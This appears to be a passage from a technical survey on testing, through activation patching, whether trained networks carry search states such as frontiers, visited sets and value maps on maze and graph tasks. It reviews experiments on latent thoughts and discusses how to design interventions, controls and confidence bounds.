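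### A field that settles without a maximum

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, describe a maze solver with something close to a value map. It works by lowering an *energy*, a function that training makes small at correct solutions. On mazes with loops, the solver has to know how far each cell is from the goal, so Hoover and colleagues added a hidden layer with one number *z* per open cell. The update is

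$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{\mu}\Big(\sum_{j \in \text{neighbours}(i)} z_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $b_i$ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and μ is a learned constant greater than 4. From a start at zero, a cell at distance *d* becomes positive after *d* + 1 updates, and the layer settles to what they call a "distance-like field", highest near the goal.

This update is also a contraction. No cell has more than four neighbours, so each update reduces the largest error to at most 4/μ of its previous size, and the field settles to the same values from any start. If μ were 5, at most 11% of a patch would remain after ten updates. A whole field copied from another maze would therefore disappear, just as a copied value map would.

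However, the update adds up the neighbours, while value iteration picks the best one. Raising and lowering a cell by the same amount therefore have equal and opposite effects on the field at every later step, but not in value iteration, as cell B on the small grid showed. An experimenter who finds a map of this kind in a trained network can patch one cell in both directions and check whether the effects are equal and opposite.

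Timing also works differently here, because the solver freezes the field once it has settled and then starts a second process, which switches off open cells until only the path remains. A patch made while the field is still settling should fade, but one made after the freeze would last through the whole second process. Even then, it might not change the path. The second process uses the ratios between the fields of neighbouring cells, so multiplying the entire field by a constant has no effect. In a long corridor with μ at 5, the field falls by a factor of about 4.8 per step. To make a cell point away from the goal, a patch would have to raise the field of its farther neighbour about 23-fold, if we ignore the learned preferences for certain directions.

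Hoover and colleagues tested the solver's design with ablations and did not patch the field. With the hidden layer, the solver found the labelled path in 999 of 1,000 test mazes in each of three training runs. Without it, the solver found the path in none. They also trained two altered versions on development mazes. One learned a separate input for each type of cell instead of receiving its input only at the goal, and the other replaced the comparison between neighbours with a separate gate for each pair. Neither solved any mazes. These results show that the solver needs the field and this way of reading it. The proof covers what happens to a patch while the field settles, but no experiment has yet changed the settled field and checked whether the path moves as the ratios predict.

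## Choosing base and source inputs and scoring the result

If the base and source have the same frontier when we patch, copying it should change nothing, so even a network with no frontier would pass the test. If they are unrelated mazes, almost anything we copy between them may change the answer. *MIB* makes the similar point that, in activation patching generally, the choice of source input largely defines the task.

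### What to match and what to vary

The base and source states should differ in the part we copy, and copying that part should change the algorithm's output. For a value map, the change in values also has to exceed the action gap. The two states should match in anything else a network could use as a shortcut, such as the number of walls, the length of the shortest route, and the *degree* of each node (its number of links).

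If a source graph has more links than the base, a patch could push the answer the right way by carrying information about node degrees (how many links each node has) rather than paths. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict which nodes of a random 20-node graph are connected by some path. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they almost never got the whole graph right when it consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten with every pair within a group linked. In a simplified transformer, they separated the weights into a part that follows paths and a part that predicts a connection when both nodes have high degrees.

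In a graph task we can avoid this by swapping the ends of two links, so that A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B. The swap can change which nodes are reachable, but every node keeps its degree. (An experiment on latent thoughts in the next section also swaps edges.)

Randomly generated graphs may also need too little search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) measures difficulty by *lookahead*, the length of the correct route or of the longest wrong path from the start, whichever is shorter. Simple random graphs mostly had a lookahead of 1 or 2, which leaves hardly any search state to patch. A model trained on them did badly on longer searches, while a model trained on graphs with evenly spread lookaheads, built so that heuristics wouldn't help, was nearly perfect on every test set.

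The network should solve both inputs without a patch, since otherwise we learn little from a failure after the patch. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, keep only the pairs that their language models answer correctly by a clear margin. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which patches models that read text and images, also requires its text pairs to have equal length and differ in exactly one token, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The resulting claim covers only inputs that pass these filters, so an experimenter should report how many pairs the filters removed.

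For some base-source pairs, the patch should leave the answer unchanged. These pairs are needed because a patch that disrupts the network can also change the answer, and if there are only two possible answers, the disrupted network can give the expected one by accident. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a logic benchmark that edits inputs instead of activations, accepts a case only if one edit changes the correct answer and another preserves it. We can do the same with patches by giving each base one source that should change the output and one that should not.

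Exact pairing of base and source inputs may matter less for fitting an alignment than for testing it. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), shuffling the base-source pairs during training lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice task by only 0.07 or 1.34 percentage points, depending on the training target.

### Two corridors with a wall in one of them

In the following design, two corridors of eight cells lead away from the start, and the goal is one cell beyond the end of both. (On a grid, the 18 cells fit around the edge of a 5 by 6 block, with the start and goal in opposite corners.) The base has a thin wall between cells 3 and 4 of the right corridor:

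```
        L1  L2  L3   L4  L5  L6  L7  L8
Start                                    Goal
        R1  R2  R3 | R4  R5  R6  R7  R8
```

The source has the wall between L3 and L4 instead. The two mazes are mirror images, so they have the same number of walls, the same shortest route length of 9 moves, and the same number of cells of each degree.

For the first three steps from the start, the two mazes have the same visited sets and the same frontiers: L1 and R1, then L2 and R2, then L3 and R3. Copying the search state at any of these steps must therefore have no effect, even though the walls differ. At step 4 the search continues only on the open side, so the frontier is L4 in the base and R4 in the source. If we copy the source frontier into the base search at any step from 4 to 8, the base search should reach the goal from the right instead of the left, because the copied frontier is already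 past the wall. At step 9 both frontiers contain only the goal, so copying the frontier can no longer change the side.

With a patch at step 5, the frontiers are:

| Step | Base | Source | Base with source frontier | Base with source frontier and visited set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | L5 | R5 | R5 | R5 |
| 6 | L6 | R6 | R4, R6 | R6 |
| 7 | L7 | R7 | R5, R7 | R7 |
| 8 | L8 | R8 | R8 | R8 |
| 9 | goal | goal | goal | goal |

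Copying the frontier is enough to change the side. But the base visited set doesn't contain R4 or R5, so the search also spreads backwards for two steps.

The early steps, where the patch should not change the answer, are the hardest part of the test to pass by accident. If a network detected the dead end immediately and stored "the left corridor is open" without searching, copying that fact from the source would change the answer at step 1 as easily as at step 5. A patch that accidentally copied the walls would also change the answer too early, because the search would then continue on the right.

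We can also move the wall. If it comes after cell *d* in both mazes, a search from the start first differs at step *d* + 1, so a deeper wall delays the first effective patch. A search that works backwards from the goal meets a deeper wall sooner, and first differs at step 9 − *d*:

| Wall after cell | First effective step, search from the start | First effective step, search from the goal |
|---|---|---|
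| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 |

With the wall after cell 4, both searches first differ at step 5, so this wall position can't distinguish them. If a network advances two cells per tick, the first tick at which the intervention has an effect should shift by one for every two cells the wall moves.

The design has a weakness when the wall is after cell 3. One side then runs out at step 4, so if every maze has a route, the goal must be on the other side. A network could record that side and ignore any later patch to the frontier. If a patch at step 4 changes the answer but a patch at step 6 doesn't, we therefore need to check whether the copied frontier still advanced.

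### Reading the first move

Many maze networks output the agent's first move. Copying the frontier and visited set isn't enough to determine that move, as in the seven-cell corridor. If we copy both sets at step 5, a route traced back from the goal stops at R5, which joined the frontier in the source run and has no parent in the base run. Stored distances don't help, because the base run has no distances for R4 or R5.

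If we copy the parents or distances as well, the trace continues through R4 and R3 to the start, and the first move is to the right. This move is wrong in the base maze, where the right corridor is blocked, but the algorithm outputs it after the patch, so the network should too. A search from the goal doesn't need the extra patch, because the last cell it reaches before the start already determines the first move.

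### Scoring an array

Suppose the maze is part of a 10 by 10 grid. We copy both sets at step 4 and read the visited set one step later. It should contain R4 and R5 instead of L4 and L5, and the other 96 cells should be the same as without the patch. Per-cell accuracy is 96% if the patch has no effect, and also 96% if the network changes those four cells correctly but changes four others by mistake.

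We therefore need separate scores. Let *D* be the set of cells where the algorithm's patched and unpatched runs differ, *x** the algorithm's patched array, and *x̂* the array we read from the patched network. Then

$$\text{change score} = \frac{|\{c \in D : \hat{x}_c = x^*_c\}|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{no-change score} = \frac{|\{c \notin D : \hat{x}_c = x^*_c\}|}{|\{c \notin D\}|}$$

The network that ignores the patch scores 0% and 100%, and the one that changes too much scores 100% and 96%.

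*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) reports a similar split for methods that predict whether editing the evidence changes a decision. One method caught 94.6% of the real changes but wrongly reported a change for 6.4% of control edits, which should change nothing. Another caught 88.3% of the real changes and wrongly reported a change for only 0.1% of control edits.

We should compute both scores at every step after the patch and give little weight to the cells we wrote ourselves. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so R5's copied entry can remain readable in later layers even if nothing uses it. R6 joining the frontier one step later is better evidence, because we did not write it there. For a value map, the tolerance has to be smaller than the predicted change. If a patch should lower a value from 0.81 to 0.73, a network that ignored the patch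 would still pass with a tolerance of 0.1.

The final action needs its own score. If the action is right but the frontiers are wrong, the network probably found its answer in some other way. If only the frontiers are right, we may have left out the parents. Changed and unchanged predictions need separate scores here too. With the wall after cell 3 and a patch at a random step from 0 to 8, we predict no change at four of the nine steps, so a network that ignores every patch still has an IIA of 44%.

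An average score can also hide which inputs the interchanges fail on. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for subsets of the inputs within which every interchange succeeds. On mazes, this could reveal that a network follows the algorithm in corridors but not in open rooms.

### Controls

Where the algorithm can predict the result of a control, we should compare the network with that prediction. For a patch at step 6 of the two-corridor maze, five useful controls are:

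| Control | Patch | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Source equal to base | Copy the base's own state | All later activations stay the same |
| Random source | Copy the state from an unrelated maze | Run the algorithm from that state; it should seldom match the intended source's prediction |
| Random direction | Change the activations by the same amount in a random direction | No exact prediction, but the search should normally stay on the left |
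| Wrong cell | Replace L6 on the frontier with R2 instead of R6 | The next frontier is empty, and the search never reaches the goal |
| Wrong step | Copy the source's state from step 2 | The search reaches the goal from the left at step 13 instead of step 9 |

The first control mainly catches programming errors. The last two are more demanding because each should have a specific effect. In one, R2's neighbours are already in the visited set, so the search has nowhere new to go. In the other, the state from step 2 is the same in both mazes, so copying it at step 6 sets the search back by four steps.

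The score should count only answers that change to the one the hypothesis predicts. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) copied intermediate states between runs of a language model that handles images as well as text. The answer changed in 13 of 384 interventions, but never to the predicted one.

### Activations that no natural input produces

A patch can combine parts of two runs into a vector that no input would produce, and the network may then respond in a way that it never does otherwise. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a small example in which the answer depends on the sign of

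$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4)$$

*h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal on every natural input and cancel out, so only *h*₃ and *h*₄ affect the answer. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives *y* = 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives *y* = −1. Copying only *h*₂ from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives *y* = −1. The patch therefore produces the source's answer by changing a number that never affects the answer in ordinary runs. The paper describes this exact arrangement as unlikely in practice, but it calls this kind of effect *pernicious*, as opposed to *harmless* changes that the rest of the network ignores.

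Unnatural vectors are common. The paper tested three methods, including a form of distributed alignment search, and in each case the altered vectors differed more from natural vectors than natural vectors differed from one another. It also proposes a test for whether such a difference is harmless. The experimenter takes the natural vectors closest to the patched one, finds the directions in which they vary, and isolates the part of the patched vector that lies outside those directions. The experimenter then adds this part to many natural vectors. If the output hardly changes for any of them, the test classifies the difference as harmless.

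The paper's remedy is to fit the alignment with a penalty on the distance between the patched vector and an average of natural vectors that already have the values the patch is supposed to produce. On an artificial task, this reduced the distance between patched and natural vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of the fitting. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering IIA. But a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the pernicious effects are gone, and the paper doesn't give a general way to identify them.

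Liu and Chen tested whether distance from natural vectors can identify patches that succeed through hidden pathways. They added such pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt but can become active after a patch, and switching them off shows which successes depended on them. On a task that asks for "he" or "she", distance from nearby natural vectors did worse than guessing in all four models, because successes through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than genuine successes were. The 2025 test and Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each direction normally varies, each did well in some cases and worse than guessing in others. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance to flag suspicious patches.

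Liu and Chen's own test records the range of each neuron downstream of the patch in ordinary runs with the same output. It then reruns the patched network with those neurons held within their ranges and measures how much of the decision disappears. When the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. The two-corridor maze suits this test because its answer is left or right. A patch that should give "right" is compared with ordinary runs where the right corridor is open.

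Fitting an alignment can make the problem worse, because the hidden pathway may be easier to fit than the network's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, when the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes came mostly through those pathways. A penalty on unusual later activity cut the share from nearly all to under 5% in GPT-2, the only model where Liu and Chen tried it. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. That is encouraging, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases where every neuron stayed in range.

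### Impossible search states are a separate problem

Unnatural activations are a different problem from states that the algorithm never reaches. Removing R from the summed vector in the T-shaped maze left a possible visited set, but the vector had the wrong length, which rescaling fixed. In the two-corridor maze, copying only the frontier at step 5 puts R5 on the frontier while the visited set doesn't contain it. Rescaling can't make that state possible, because the frontier and visited set contradict each other.

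*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that patching is guaranteed to give a natural vector, whichever coordinates are patched, only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is itself natural. If a network stores a frontier as one yes-or-no entry per cell, this condition requires every subset of cells to be a natural frontier. Hardly any subsets are, so thorough cell-level patching is bound to create impossible frontiers.

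If the alignment is correct, every impossible state has an unnatural activation, because a natural activation would translate into a possible state. A distance test may therefore flag patches that produce impossible states, even when the network handles them exactly as the algorithm does. The penalty doesn't help either, because it needs ordinary runs with the desired values, and no ordinary run has the values of an impossible state. The experimenter should score these patches separately from those that produce possible states.

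Copying both sets in the two-corridor maze also leaves a contradiction, because from step 4 on, the copied state implies that the search has passed a wall that is still there in the base. We could instead use the same maze with a different start, as in the seven-cell corridor earlier, so that the copied state fits the walls but not the start. Using both designs would show whether the network's success depends on one kind of contradiction.

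### Statistical guarantees for the score

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from a limited number of interventions is an estimate. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the experimenter fixed that number in advance, but many experimenters watch the results as they arrive, stop when the score looks good, or search for failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a method that allows for these practices.

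The experimenter first specifies a distribution of base inputs, a distribution of interventions (which sources, steps and cells to use) and a score between 0 and 1. The method then gives a *confidence sequence*, a range for the true average score that narrows as results arrive. With a 95% sequence, the probability that the range ever excludes the true average is at most 5%, however often the experimenter looks and whenever the experiment stops. In the simplest version, the range after *n* interventions is the observed average plus or minus

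$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

where δ is 0.05 for a 95% sequence. After 1,000 interventions this is 9.5 percentage points either way, compared with 4.3 for the corresponding interval with *n* fixed in advance.

A second version, based on a betting argument, adapts to how much the scores vary, so it needs far fewer interventions when nearly all of them succeed. Asiaee tested both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing it with reduced networks that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each intervention swapped a random selection of the retained units. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, one reduced network with 256 units agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. The betting version established agreement of at least 90% after 64 interventions, while the simple version needed 1,141. Even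 for a perfect match, the betting version needs 64 interventions to establish agreement of at least 90% and 125 to establish at least 95%.

When each unit had a 50% chance instead, agreement for the same reduced network fell to 68.9%, and none of the twelve reduced networks reached 90%. Agreement could drop similarly in a search experiment when patches grow from a few cells to half the map, so the score means little unless the experimenter reports how the patches were chosen.

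The method also lets the experimenter aim some interventions at suspected weaknesses. It draws the rest from the original distribution and weights each score to correct for the difference. This keeps the estimate unbiased but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of interventions needed. To show that agreement was below 70% for one reduced network, ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 interventions, and a sampler that learned from past failures needed 118. To show that agreement was above 90% for another, random sampling needed 1,217 and the learning sampler needed 3,800.

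The guarantee requires bounded scores and independently drawn base inputs, and an adaptive sampler must choose each intervention before seeing its score. The sampler may favour certain sources or steps, but not certain bases. Search experiments can easily violate independence because each pair of mazes allows a patch at every step and cell. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* ran 384 interventions by testing 24 locations on the same 16 pairs, and warns against treating them as 384 separate problems. At 95% confidence, no successes in 384 independent trials would put the true rate below 0.8%, while no successes in 16 would only put it below 17%.

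For the two-corridor maze, we can draw a new base-source pair and a random step for each intervention, or average the scores across all steps of a pair. We should also vary the corridor length, the bends and the position on the grid, because the basic layout has only seven places for the wall between corridor cells.

Testing several locations and reporting the best one also inflates the score. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the allowed error among the locations, so each of 20 locations gets 0.25% instead of 5%. The guarantee still covers only the average score. A hidden pathway that produces the predicted answers raises that average just as a real frontier would.

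## Experiments on frontiers and reachable sets in graph tasks

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, came closest to copying a whole frontier from one run of a trained network into another. They trained small transformers to decide which node of a graph is reachable from a given root, then moved single latent thoughts between runs on two versions of the same graph. Other researchers have removed or patched latent thoughts in models trained on a very similar task and found almost no effect, so design details matter.

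### Two swapped edges and one transplanted thought

Cheng and Zhang's task, like that of Zhu and colleagues, requires the model to choose between two candidate nodes. Each edge from A to B appears as a statement, "A is B", and the graphs have no cycles. The correct candidate was 3 to 6 edges away in training and 7 to 12 edges away in the harder test.

They trained five versions of the same four-layer transformer from random weights. One answered immediately, and another wrote out a proof first. A third received six copies of a learned pause token, which gave it more computation but no new information. The last two each produced six latent thoughts and learned from the final answer alone. The full-latent model could still read the problem while answering, whereas the bottleneck-latent model could read it only while producing its thoughts and had to answer from those alone.

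Most versions did well at the training lengths. On longer problems the two latent models did best, with the bottleneck model slightly ahead, and the model that wrote proofs did worst. Cheng and Zhang traced part of this to shortcuts. In the training graphs, the correct candidate tends to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one. Reversing that pattern strongly affected the direct and pause models, but the latent ones much less. The proof-writing model used a different shortcut, based on the degrees of the nodes next to the root.

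For the main experiment they needed pairs of graphs that differ only in where the root leads. A four-hop example has two chains:

```
root  → a1 → a2 → a3 → A
other → b1 → b2 → b3 → B
```

The source input comes from applying the degree-preserving swap described earlier to two edges at the same depth. At depth 3, a2 → a3 and b2 → b3 become a2 → b3 and b2 → a3, so the root now leads to B. The order of the statements stays the same.

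Breadth-first search gives a clear prediction for such a pair. Its frontiers are identical for the first two steps, so copying one of those has no effect. At step 3 the base frontier contains a3 and the source frontier contains b3. If we copy the source frontier then, the search goes on from b3 to B, although none of the base's edges has changed. A swap at depth *d* should therefore matter only from step *d* onwards. (This is the movable wall of the two-corridor maze in another form, and a search that worked back from each candidate would again give the opposite pattern.)

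Cheng and Zhang ran each model on both graphs and replaced thought *t* of the base run with thought *t* of the source run. They kept the processed prompt and earlier thoughts unchanged, recomputed the later thoughts, and counted how often the answer changed to the source's. For the bottleneck model on eight-hop problems, the results form a triangle on a plot of depth against step. Transplants for shallow swaps work from early thoughts onwards, while those for deep swaps work only at later thoughts.

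The half of the triangle where the transplant has no effect is the more informative one, as with the movable wall, because a late thought may contain the answer. A model that had worked out the answer while reading the problem would have responded to the transplant at every step. The direction of the triangle is also evidence against a purely backward search, and degree shortcuts can't explain it because the swap preserves degrees.

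The full-latent model showed a less clear triangle, and the pause model showed none. The pause model is a weak control, though, because it receives the same learned vector at every pause position in both runs, so swapping them would change nothing.

### What the whole-thought transplant leaves open

Cheng and Zhang replaced the entire thought in every transplant, never just one node within the frontier. The triangle records only the final answer, not whether the next thought held the frontier that breadth-first search predicts. A thought that tracked only one node on the right chain could produce the same triangle as a thought that held the whole frontier. To tell them apart, an experimenter could exchange a3 for b3 while leaving the frontier's side branches in place, or change only a side branch and check whether its descendants appear in the next thought.

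A separate comparison involves the whole frontier, but it is correlational. For every pair of problems, Cheng and Zhang measured how much the model's thoughts differed and how much the frontiers at a given depth differed, then correlated the two measures. In the latent models, deeper frontiers matched later thoughts best. The match with a backward search showed no clear order in any model.

Their definition of a frontier also differs from the one used in breadth-first search. Their frontier at depth *d* contains every node at the end of some path of exactly *d* edges, including nodes already visited. If the root has edges to *a* and *b*, and *a* has an edge to *b*, then *b* is in the frontier at depth 1 and again at depth 2. But they describe the circuit as if the thought holds the nodes currently reachable, which would make it a visited set. The transplant can't show which of the two the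 thought contains. Since the graphs have no cycles, a search will finish even without a record of visited nodes, so the model has little need for a visited set.

### More than one hop per thought

The model has six thoughts for problems of up to 12 hops, so to solve the longest ones by forward search it must advance two hops per thought on average. Cheng and Zhang therefore call the search "soft", in contrast to a loop that takes exactly one hop at a time. Without a fixed match between thoughts and search steps, experimenters can't predict from the algorithm exactly which transplants should succeed, so they can't compute an interchange intervention accuracy. The slope of the triangle's edge could supply this match. At two hops per thought, for instance, the first effective thought should come one thought later for every two levels of depth.

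They also reasoned that a soft search should tolerate a small change in the number of thoughts. The bottleneck model kept its accuracy on long problems with five or seven thoughts instead of six. The full-latent model lost accuracy with five, and the pause model with seven. This fits their account but is fairly weak support for it. An ordinary breadth-first search that keeps its visited set would also tolerate an extra step, and the result with five thoughts shows only that the model didn't need all six.

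### Eight components that carry the search

Cheng and Zhang pruned the bottleneck model to find out which parts of it do this. Each of its four layers has four attention heads and one feed-forward block (MLP), for a total of 20 components. They replaced components one at a time with their average output, starting with those that mattered least. They stopped when any further removal would have lowered agreement with the full model's choices below 90% or made the difference between the two candidates' scores too hard to predict.

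Eight components remained after pruning. On problems of 7 to 12 hops not used for pruning, this circuit agreed with the full model 90.9% of the time. Keeping only the other twelve components gave 52.7% agreement, and keeping eight random components gave 55.8%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates.

They then repeated the transplant inside the pruned model, on new eight-hop pairs with the swap at depth 4. At the best step, the transplant raised the share of source answers by 63.9 percentage points, compared with 69.9 in the full model. Random circuits of the same size lost most of the effect. So the eight components preserve both the ordinary answers and the response to the transplant, and preserving the response is a harder test for a circuit. Even in the full model, the transplant made no difference on many pairs, possibly because the model answers from all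 six thoughts, and those before the transplant still come from the base run.

One attention head in the last layer appears to look up the edges. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* at each earlier position, and copies the *value* from positions where the two match. When Cheng and Zhang changed the left side of a statement "A is B", the effect on the answer came mainly through the head's keys, and when they changed the right side, it came mainly through the head's values. The head finds an edge by its source node and copies its target node, much as in Zhu and colleagues' construction of superposed frontiers.

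The feed-forward block in the same layer helps turn what the head retrieves into the next thought. For one update, Cheng and Zhang replaced the head's output with its output from the matched run. The next state moved much further towards that run when the block's output could change in response than when it was held fixed. Changing the block alone had little effect. These tests exchange parts of the update rule rather than the search state.

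Three heads in the last layer also compare the current thought with the two candidates. Replacing the heads' queries with those from a search that starts at the other chain's root reduced the correct candidate's lead. So did replacing the candidates' keys with those from a graph where the two chains swap end candidates. Making both replacements restored the lead. The candidates' keys must therefore already contain information about the chains that lead to them. If the model traces a few edges back from each candidate while reading the problem, its search is partly two-sided, which could help explain how it covers more than one hop per thought. Cheng and Zhang do not test this.

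### Frontier-like patterns without recurrence

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied ProsQA, the original graph task, using a pretrained GPT-2. They trained it with Coconut, which starts from written reasoning steps and replaces them in stages with latent thoughts.

After *k* thoughts, they made the model begin a statement and measured the probability that it gave to each node *k* steps from the root. As Coconut went deeper, it gave more probability to nodes that lead to the answer, and spread its probability over fewer nodes. Earlier researchers had taken this pattern as a sign of breadth-first search. But a version with learned pause tokens in place of thoughts, trained in the same stages, showed the same pattern. A version that kept the latent thoughts but mixed the training stages at random showed the reverse. The pattern therefore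 depended on the training schedule and did not need recurrence. (A model with pause tokens could still search from layer to layer, so this doesn't rule out a frontier in either model.)

Removing all of Coconut's latent thoughts lowered its accuracy on the graph task only from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic problems, the same removal lowered a separately trained Coconut model's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, so latent thoughts can matter in this kind of model.

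Aswal and colleagues then patched activations. They ran the model on a source problem and on a base problem with a different answer, copied activations from the source run into the base run at chosen positions, and measured how far the output moved towards the source output. Copying activations at the prompt positions moved it most of the way, but copying them at the thought positions did not move it, even when they replaced all the thoughts together.

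This last result is weaker evidence against a frontier than it may seem. The base was another problem from the dataset, so the patched run still had the base's edges and question. Even if the copied thoughts held the source's frontier perfectly, breadth-first search would continue from those nodes through the base's graph and would not be expected to reach the source's answer. The null result does show that the thoughts don't carry a finished answer that overrides the prompt, whereas in arithmetic they partly did.

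On the graph task, each of Coconut's thoughts was almost a copy of the one before, and predicting no change explained 99% of the variance. A frontier that moves at every step should change the vector more than that, unless it takes up a very small part of it. The thoughts can still affect the answer, however. Aswal and colleagues found the few directions in the thoughts that most affect the answer and amplified the thoughts along them. In a version of Coconut built on a Llama model with a billion parameters, tenfold amplification changed 93.0% of the answers, while amplifying them along random directions changed none. This is steering, so it doesn't show what the thoughts contain. Patching the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks separately also had small effects at the thought positions.

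### Removing thoughts from pretrained and newly trained models

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, ran the removal test on both kinds of model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three models from the SmolLM2 family on ProsQA, and trained others from random weights on a simplified version with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. Their figures and those of Aswal and colleagues fit together well:

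| Model | Starting weights | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 (Aswal and colleagues) | Pretrained | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Coconut with mixed stages, GPT-2 (Aswal and colleagues) | Pretrained | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | Pretrained | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Coconut, SmolLM2-135M (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | Pretrained | 93.3% | 92.3% |
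| Coconut, 2 layers (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | Random | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Coconut, 12 layers (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | Random | 91.2% | 34.1% |

When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the thoughts through the model's output layer, the fine-tuned GPT-2 favoured the final answer from the start. The models trained from scratch favoured the correct next node but gave its neighbours some probability, and the node they favoured moved along the route from one thought to the next. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues measured in their small model, and the removal test also shows that the thoughts are needed.

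The size of that drop is hard to interpret, because 13.8% is far below the 50% that guessing would give. The models may score this low because, like the model of Zhu and colleagues, they learned to name the *i*-th node on the route after *i* thoughts. Without any thoughts, they may name a node near the root instead of choosing a candidate. The drop also varied between training runs, and another set of three two-layer models averaged 30.9% without thoughts.

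Width also mattered. Two models had about 15 million parameters each. The one with 2 layers and 768 numbers per vector scored 96.0% with its thoughts and 30.9% without them. The one with 12 layers and 320 numbers per vector scored only 72.4% with its thoughts and 70.0% without them. A shortage of separate directions can't fully explain the difference, since 320 dimensions are plenty for 40 symbols.

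Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary language-model training teaches a network to commit to one word, which would make it harder to hold several nodes at once. They fed Pythia-1B equal blends of several words and found that its uncertainty collapsed in the last layers, an effect that grew during pretraining. They also tested blended inputs in QwQ-32B on maths problems. Replacing a blend with its most likely word barely changed the activations (average cosine similarity 0.996), partly because one word already dominated most blends. But training on written text is not enough to cause the collapse, since one of their small models first learned to write out its steps and still kept several nodes in its thoughts afterwards.

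### Why the results differ

The experiment with the triangle and the one with the null result differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Cheng and Zhang, bottleneck model | Aswal and colleagues, Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained GPT-2 |
| Training | Final answers only | Written steps, replaced by thoughts in stages |
| Can it read the problem while answering? | No | Yes |
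| Source problem | Same problem with two edge destinations swapped | Another problem with a different answer |
| Effect of patching thoughts | Depends on depth and step | None |

Access to the problem may partly explain why some models depend on their thoughts more than others, but it doesn't by itself make a model ignore them. The bottleneck model could reach an answer only through its thoughts, so it had to depend on them, whereas Coconut could answer directly from the prompt. But the small models of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also had access to the prompt and still depended heavily on their thoughts. Access may weaken the dependence, as the blurred triangle of the full-latent model suggests.

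That leaves the pretrained weights and the staged training, which have mostly been used together. A pretrained model's general abilities may make it easier to solve the problem in a single pass than to learn a new use for its thoughts. ProsQA also makes a single-pass solution easier, because the way it generates graphs creates Cheng and Zhang's degree shortcut. In their experiments, the pause model was the one that relied on this shortcut. The pause version of GPT-2 reached 95.4% and did equally well without the pauses. A similar shortcut could explain this, but Aswal and colleagues did not vary the degrees.

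The most direct test would combine the two designs by fine-tuning a pretrained GPT-2 with the bottleneck and then applying the edge swaps. A triangle would suggest that prompt access had been the obstacle, while the absence of one would point to pretraining. The edge-swapped pairs would also be useful for testing the existing Coconut model, because breadth-first search predicts a definite answer for them but not for the unrelated source problems they would replace.

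### Exchanging thoughts at random

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) exchanged thoughts between unrelated questions. They used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a logic dataset, and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Exchanging latent thoughts changed between 8% and 23% of the answers and never lowered accuracy by more than 3.4 percentage points. Exchanging written reasoning changed between 53% and 75% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points.

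Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are placeholders rather than steps of reasoning. That seems a fair description of most of the effect for these models and questions. The result has little bearing on search, since exam questions contain no graph and randomly exchanging thoughts has no predicted outcome. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because a written argument often states its answer, and a model that receives another question's argument may repeat that answer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) saw a similar dependence on the task in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. When they set single thoughts to zero, more answers changed in arithmetic than in commonsense questions, where the share that changed mostly stayed below 10%.

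### Merging reachable sets from layer to layer

Saparov and colleagues, whose measure of lookahead came up in the choice of input pairs, looked for search within a single pass through a transformer rather than in latent thoughts. Their model had six layers with one attention head each. Given the edges of a graph, a start node and a goal node, it had to output the next node on a route from start to goal.

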